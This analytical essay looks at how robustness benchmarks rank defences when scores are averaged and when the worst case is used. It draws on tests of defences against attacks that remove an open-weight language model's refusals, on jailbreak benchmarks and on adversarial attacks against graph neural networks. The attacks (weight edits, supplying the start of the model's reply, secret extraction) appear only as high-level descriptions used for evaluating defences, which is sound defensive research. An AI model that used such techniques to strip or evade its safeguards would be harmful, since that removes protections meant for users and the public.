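Anyone can download an open-weight model and edit it, so its developer cannot rely on monitoring or blocking attackers. Brugere and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, tested defences against attacks that remove such a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five attacks edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The fifth supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

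They compared six published defences with their own method, INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the internal signal that the weight-editing attacks look for. They applied the defences to eight base models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, although one defence, AMRA, did not work with Phi-4. Their main score is a composite:

composite = (1 − harm) × usability × retained knowledge

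- **Harm** is the average or the maximum harm score over the five attacks.
- **Usability** is the lowest of three shares: responses that are well formed, responses that address the question, and harmless requests that the model does not refuse.
- **Retained knowledge** is the defended model's score on the MMLU exam divided by the base model's score, up to a limit of 1.

The composite score includes a usability factor because a model can get a low harm score simply by failing to answer the question. On the base model Gemma-2-2B, AMRA had an average harm score of 0.007, the lowest of any defence, but only 17% of its responses addressed the question. Its composite score was 0.083, compared with 0.660 for the undefended model.

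Two other defences, LAT and ART, show how the maximum changes the result. On OLMo-2-1B, LAT's harm scores were 0.001, 0.009, 0.042, 0.206 and 0.751. Its average harm was 0.202, its usability 0.881 and its retained knowledge also 0.881, so its two composites are:

- with average harm: 0.798 × 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.620
- with maximum harm: 0.249 × 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.193

ART's harm scores ranged only from 0.233 to 0.421. It scored 0.608 with average harm, slightly below LAT, but 0.527 with maximum harm.

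Across all the base models, the composites were:

| Defence | With average harm | Rank | With maximum harm | Rank | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 1 | 0.741 | 1 | 7% |
| RR | 0.563 | 2 | 0.323 | 4 | 43% |
| ART | 0.556 | 3 | 0.403 | 2 | 28% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 4 | 0.215 | 7 | 58% |
| Booster | 0.474 | 5 | 0.225 | 6 | 53% |
| No defence | 0.469 | 6 | 0.170 | 8 | 64% |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 7 | 0.230 | 5 | 41% |
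| AMRA | 0.378 | 8 | 0.326 | 3 | 14% |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.43, but only 0.14 without INSEP. INSEP's closest rival also changes on five of the eight base models.

AMRA's rise from last to third does not mean it is a good defence. On any one base model, usability and retained knowledge are the same in both composites, so the percentage loss depends only on harm. AMRA loses little because its harm scores are low and fairly even, but its poor usability lowers both composites. Booster on Mistral-7B is a more extreme case, losing only about 8% from a composite that was already just 0.039 because only about a tenth of its responses were well formed. INSEP's small loss is impressive only because its composite was high to begin with.

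### The Mistral-7B exception

INSEP ranks first on all eight base models with average harm, and on seven with maximum harm. The exception is Mistral-7B, where RR overtakes it:

| Mistral-7B | INSEP | RR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average harm | 0.295 | 0.011 |
| Maximum harm | 0.373 | 0.013 |
| Usability | 0.940 | 0.621 |
| Composite with average harm | 0.629 | 0.583 |
| Composite with maximum harm | 0.559 | 0.581 |

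RR resisted every attack, but 38% of its responses were not well formed, and the composite score penalises it heavily for this. When the composite uses average harm, the penalty leaves RR behind INSEP. Using maximum harm instead lowers INSEP's score enough to put RR ahead.

RR's lead of 0.022 is weak evidence, because RR's composite with average harm had a standard error of 0.086 across three training runs. An operator might also reasonably reject both defences, since RR would frustrate ordinary users and INSEP would leave the model open to attack.

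Removing one attack changes which defence ranks first on Mistral-7B too. Without the attack that supplies the start of the reply, ART leads INSEP by 0.621 to 0.615 when results are summarised by average harm. INSEP and ART were both trained against this kind of attack, but most of the other defences were not. INSEP's developers also designed the comparison, and the prompts in the weight-editing attacks largely overlapped with those in INSEP's training data.

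### Why does one ranking hold and the other change?

Defences can rank differently on average and maximum harm because the gap between the two measures varies from one defence to another. A defence with lower average harm than another has higher maximum harm only when its gap is larger by more than the difference between their averages. Rankings therefore hold when the strongest attacks raise every defence's harm above its average by similar amounts, or when the averages are far apart. They change when some defences have a serious weakness that others lack.

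The harm scores from Brugere and colleagues show this without the usability factor. Each figure is an average over base models, and lower is better:

| Attack or summary | INSEP | AMRA | LAT | RR | ART |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight edit 1 | 0.104 | 0.137 | 0.043 | 0.286 | 0.386 |
| Weight edit 2 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.436 | 0.281 | 0.368 |
| Weight edit 3 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.242 | 0.351 |
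| Automated weight edit | 0.081 | 0.215 | 0.506 | 0.571 | 0.371 |
| Supplied start of reply | 0.036 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.161 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.225 | 0.308 | 0.352 |
| Three highest | 0.099 | 0.184 | 0.360 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| GRB's weights | 0.106 | 0.201 | 0.433 | 0.475 | 0.378 |
| Maximum | 0.113 | 0.215 | 0.506 | 0.571 | 0.386 |

LAT leads ART by 0.127 on average harm. But LAT's maximum harm is 0.281 above its average, while ART's is only 0.034 above, so ART leads by 0.120 on maximum harm. ART is fifth on the average, fourth on the three highest results, and third on the last two scores. INSEP leads on all four scores and would lead under any other weights that meet the conditions of the running-totals test.

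Averaging over base models before taking the maximum understates the harm an attacker can cause. The most damaging attack on ART varies between base models, so averaging each attack's harm across them lowers the maximum. Taking the maximum for each base model and then averaging raises ART's harm from 0.386 to 0.520. LAT's rises to 0.602 while RR's stays at 0.571, so LAT becomes worse than RR. This calculation is more realistic because an attacker who has downloaded a particular model can choose the best attack on it.

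Tuning a defence against only some attacks can create the same kind of weakness. Brugere and colleagues used an automated search to tune five of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, trying 100 versions of each. To save time, the search considered harm under only two of the five attacks. The table shows the best version of three rivals by composite with average harm. The last column follows from their published harm, usability and knowledge scores:

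| Tuned defence | Highest harm score | Composite with average harm | Composite with maximum harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RR | 0.824 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.025 | 0.743 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.446 | 0.730 | 0.51 |

RR's harm score was at most 0.031 under four of the attacks but 0.824 under the fifth, which the search did not use. RR therefore ranks first of the three by average harm but last by maximum harm. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the third column may be noise, but the differences in the last column are much larger.

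The attacks in b³ probably make such reversals less likely. Bazinska and colleagues tested every successful attack from the game on seven models and kept those with the highest average scores. The chosen attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the weaker ones they released publicly. This selection produced a demanding set of attacks, but it removed many that could expose a weakness in only one model.

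The models' averages were also far apart. One of the b³ tables lists vulnerability scores for models that reason before answering, ranging from 0.20 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3-32B. Grok 4's peak would have to be 0.39 higher than Qwen3-32B's for the two to change places.

### Do other benchmarks show the same pattern?

JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, provides a small table for checking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes its results for four attacks on four undefended models. The models are old, and the table ranks models instead of defences, but the calculation is the same. All figures are success rates in per cent, and the last four rows are calculated from the others:

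| Attack or summary | Llama-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack 1 | 0 | 34 | 71 | 69 |
| Attack 2 | 3 | 4 | 47 | 80 |
| Attack 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Attack 4 | 90 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Average | 23.3 | 29.0 | 52.8 | 82.0 |
| Three highest | 31.0 | 38.7 | 70.3 | 86.3 |
| GRB's weights | 63.8 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| Maximum | 90 | 78 | 93 | 90 |

Llama-2 is the safest model by the average and the three highest results, while GPT-4 is safest by GRB's weights and the maximum. Llama-2 almost completely resisted three attacks but failed under the fourth, so by the maximum alone it ties with Vicuna, which failed under all four. Someone who expects attackers to find the fourth attack would still prefer GPT-4, although the 78% attack success rate against it is still high.

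Averages remain common in newer work. *SecurityLingua* (2025) compares defences on three models using four JailbreakBench attacks, and reports both the separate results and an average. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) averages each attack's success over six models, then picks effective attacks from each of several categories, leaving five for the later tests of defences. Choosing by category limits the influence of near-duplicates, but ranking attacks by average success could discard one that is unusually good against a particular defence.

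*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to stop two language models from revealing a secret. A team could enter one defence for each model and was ranked by whichever scored better, the opposite of a worst-case summary. Each defence started with a value of 1, which the organisers multiplied by 0.85 whenever another team extracted its secret.

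Suppose two teams broke one of Team A's defences and 20 broke the other, while three teams broke each of Team B's. Team A would rank higher because its better defence would be worth 0.72, while each of Team B's would be worth 0.61. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is to find the best single defence and its owner can choose which model to use. It would be a poor guide for someone who has to protect both models, because Team A's other defence would be worth only 0.04.

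## Can results against a fixed list of attacks show that a defence works?

A fixed list of attacks can prove that a defence has a weakness, but it can't prove that the defence would withstand an attack outside the list. This limit applies to every summary score. Suppose a benchmark's rules permit a large set of attacks P, and the organisers run a shorter list L taken from it. For any defence,

lowest accuracy over P ≤ lowest accuracy over L ≤ any summary score over L

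The first inequality holds because searching more attacks can only lower the minimum accuracy found or leave it unchanged. The second holds because an average is never lower than the smallest number in it. All of GRB's scores are therefore upper bounds on a defence's accuracy against the best permitted attack, and the table doesn't show how far above that accuracy they are.

The lowest results of four models in the grb-aminer table, in per cent, show how much one new attack can lower the bound:

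| Model | Lowest result without TDGIA | Lowest result with TDGIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 67.72 | 67.69 |
| R-GCN | 64.06 | 61.99 |
| TAGCN+AT | 63.77 | 57.24 |
| GAT | 63.58 | 56.63 |

Before TDGIA, the last three models were within half a point of one another in accuracy. TDGIA widened that range to more than five points. GAT+AT's accuracy hardly changed, but the next attack might lower it as TDGIA lowered the others'.

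### Choosing an attack or designing one

Worst-case accuracy assumes an attacker who picks the best of several ready-made attacks. Under per-input scoring, the attacker can pick a different attack for each input, but only from the same list. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and builds an attack to get around it.

Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between nodes whose features are too dissimilar before running an ordinary graph neural network. This works well against attacks that mostly link dissimilar nodes, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid the filter by adding only links it will keep. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes other defences that depend on similar clues. One learns a corrected graph, assuming that an attacker's links disturb properties of real graphs. Another gives less weight to links between dissimilar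 nodes.

Other models take more work to attack, because most strong attacks follow the gradient and these models don't provide a usable one. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) attacks a newer family of networks in which a node can draw on every other node, not only its neighbours. Some of these networks use whole numbers, such as the number of links a node has or the number of steps between two nodes. These can't change by small amounts, so there is no gradient to follow.

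The researchers replaced these parts with smooth versions that give the same predictions on any real graph but also accept partial links. If a node has 3.25 links, the smooth version mixes 75% of the network's learned values for three links with 25% of those for four. A link with a 10% chance of existing gets a length of 1/0.1 = 10 steps, so an unlikely link barely shortens any path. The attacker searches for an attack on the smooth version, converts the result into a real graph and uses it on the original model.

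With these methods, injecting nodes that changed 2% of a graph's links could halve a model's accuracy. Foth and colleagues ran nine attacks and plotted the strongest at each budget, so their figures are also minimums over a list, and therefore upper bounds on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Designing attacks for the target tightens the bound but doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

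The main test of graph defences against adaptive attacks is the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven popular ones to represent the main strategies:

| What the defence changes | Defence | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| The graph | Jaccard-GCN | delete links between dissimilar nodes |
| The graph | SVD-GCN | keep only the broad pattern of links |
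| The graph | Pro-GNN | learn a cleaned graph along with the model |
| The network's design | GNNGuard | give less weight to links between dissimilar nodes |
| The network's design | R-GCN | represent features as probability distributions |
| The network's design | Soft-Median-GDC | combine neighbours with a kind of median, which extreme values affect less |
| The training | GRAND | drop features at random and train for consistent answers |

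Mujkanovic and colleagues used full knowledge of each defence to design attacks against it, whereas GRB relies mostly on transfer attacks. They added and removed links instead of injecting nodes, and tested both poisoning and evasion.

The adaptive attacks lowered the defences' measured robustness by about 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. These results are compatible with R-GCN's fourth place in GRB's weighted ranking, six places above plain GAT, because GRB tested R-GCN against attacks prepared on another model, whereas the 2022 study tested it against attacks prepared for R-GCN.

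The study does not show that GRB's leader, GAT+AT, would fail too, because it left out adversarial training and let attackers rewrite existing links, which GRB's attackers cannot do. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that adversarial training had disappointed on graphs partly because of flaws in how earlier work set up the learning problem. After fixing those flaws, they found it to be a state-of-the-art defence against changes to links. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for GAT+AT, since GRB's attacks inject nodes.

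Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the graphs that their attacks produced, so that other researchers could test new defences without designing an attack first. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes this "unit test" as containing about 2,700 graphs based on two citation datasets, with up to 15% of the links changed. A defence that fails the test has a real weakness, but passing is only a minimum standard. The graphs were made to defeat seven other defences, so for a new defence they are transfer attacks from a fixed list.

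### What has later work added?

Several later defences respond to the 2022 result. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a network called RUNG in response to the "false sense of security" that adaptive attacks had exposed. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues found RUNG to be the best defence on two datasets where linked nodes often belong to different classes. When attackers made one change to the graph after training, none of the seven attacks fooled RUNG more than 2.7% of the time on average. When they made the change before training, one attack succeeded 20.5% of the time. A table that covers only evasion (attacks made after training), as GRB's does, would leave out the second result.

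On three datasets where linked nodes tend to share a class, GNNGuard was the best of the seven defences in the 2022 study. A single change fooled it about 5% of the time when made after training and 6% when made before. But on Chameleon, one of the other two datasets, every attack had a 0.00% success rate against GNNGuard because it had deleted every link in the graph. Ngo and colleagues attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly beforehand, so this result doesn't reflect any accuracy lost by ignoring the links. A reader would have to check GNNGuard's accuracy without an attack to see how much was lost.

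These results don't overturn the 2022 findings, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks built to defeat a defence's central mechanism. They did aim one existing attack, PR-BCD, directly at the defended models, and it performed only marginally better or worse than the version prepared on a stand-in. That small difference doesn't show that adapting attacks gains little, because aiming a standard attack at a new target is a weak form of adaptation. If part of the defence gives no useful gradient, the attack may need redesigning, as it did for the graph transformers.

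Some papers that propose defences now include adaptive tests. *RGDM* (2026) proposes adding synthetic graph structures to the training data. In the usual test, the attacker alters the graph before this step, so the defence may dilute the damage. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows about the step and alters the finished graph, changing up to 25% of the links with a standard poisoning attack called Metattack. *RGDM* still improved on SG-GSR, the network it was protecting, on every dataset, with p-values below 0.05. The gain in these runs is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the p-values don't cover other attacks, and the paper restricts its claim to the attacks it tested at the 25% limit.

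### GRB's case for hiding the target

The GRB team did not use adaptive attacks because they consider attackers who cannot see the target more realistic, and because they argue that a defence for general use has to face many attacks. Ngo and colleagues limit their benchmark for a similar reason, saying that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Zou and colleagues doubt that real attackers can rewrite any link they like, as the attacks in the 2022 study do, and the 2026 survey expresses the same doubt.

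A fixed list of attacks also makes comparison fairer in one respect, because every defence faces the same attacks. The result of an adaptive attack depends partly on the attacker's skill and the time they spend. If a team spends a month attacking Defence A and an afternoon attacking Defence B, B may look stronger only because the team tested it less thoroughly.

Adding an adaptive attack to GRB's table would therefore make the comparison between models unfair. Suppose an attack designed for GAT+AT reduced its accuracy to 50% and had no effect on the other nine models. With this seventh entry, GAT+AT's average would fall from 67.90% to 65.34%, putting it second, and its weighted accuracy would fall from 67.74% to about 56.0%, putting it last. The weighted score would correctly reflect a serious weakness, but the other nine models would rank higher partly because nobody had designed an attack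 for them. A separate column for the best adaptive result, with a note of how much effort went into the attack, would keep it apart from the results against the fixed attacks.

GRB accepts, as Carlini and colleagues do, that a defender cannot count on a method staying secret. This weakens its argument, because the transfer results no longer apply once the attacker knows the method. The hidden-target setting is a reasonable model of an outsider's first attempts, but a poor basis for deciding whether a system will stay safe for years.

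### Which claims can a fixed table support?

The safest conclusion from a fixed list of attacks is that a defence has a weakness. For example, TDGIA greatly lowered plain GAT's accuracy within GRB's rules. Adaptive attacks might lower it further, but no later result can change that finding.

A fixed table can also support a comparison if the claim states the conditions. For example, GAT+AT was more accurate than GAT under all five of GRB's injection attacks, on that dataset and within those limits on injected nodes. That result is useful to an operator who expects attackers to reuse published methods without knowing the model.

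GAT+AT would not necessarily beat GAT if both faced their best possible attacks. The table gives upper bounds of 67.69% for GAT+AT and 56.63% for GAT, and the true worst cases could lie anywhere below them. If the best attacks reduced GAT+AT to 40% and GAT to 50%, both bounds would still be correct, but they would rank the defences in the wrong order. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the missing attacks have no results to weight.

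The table gives even less support to a claim that a defence is secure. GAT+AT's results are all within 0.4 points of one another, but nobody designed any of those attacks to exploit its particular weaknesses. Before relying on the defence, an operator would want a serious attempt to break that particular model. Even that would give only a tighter upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

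### What does a certified guarantee add?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. The share of test items that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under every such attack, as opposed to the upper bound that an attack provides. Mujkanovic and colleagues make this distinction too. The true worst case lies between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best permitted attack ≤ lowest accuracy in the table

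One simple kind of certificate uses voting. The defender sorts a graph's links into 100 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the link itself. The model then classifies a node 100 times, once with each group of links alone, and the most common answer is the final prediction. Adding or removing a link affects only one group, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose the correct class gets 60 votes, the runner-up 30 and the other classes 10. Each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two votes. After 14 changes the correct class still wins, by 46 votes to 44 at worst, but 15 changes could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore safe against any attack that changes up to 14 links, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks by people who know exactly how the defence works.

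Certificates can also show which of two defences has the better worst case when results against a fixed list of attacks do not. If a certificate proved that GAT+AT keeps at least 60% accuracy under every attack GRB permits, GAT+AT would have a better worst case than GAT, which TDGIA has already reduced to 56.63%.

To provide the guarantee in this example, the model makes 100 predictions instead of one. Each uses about 1% of the links and loses much of the information that makes neighbours useful, so accuracy without an attack is likely to fall. The guarantee covers changed links but not altered features on existing nodes, and one injected node with 15 links could be enough to exceed its limit. A low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a defence is weak, because the true worst-case accuracy may be much higher than the proof can establish.
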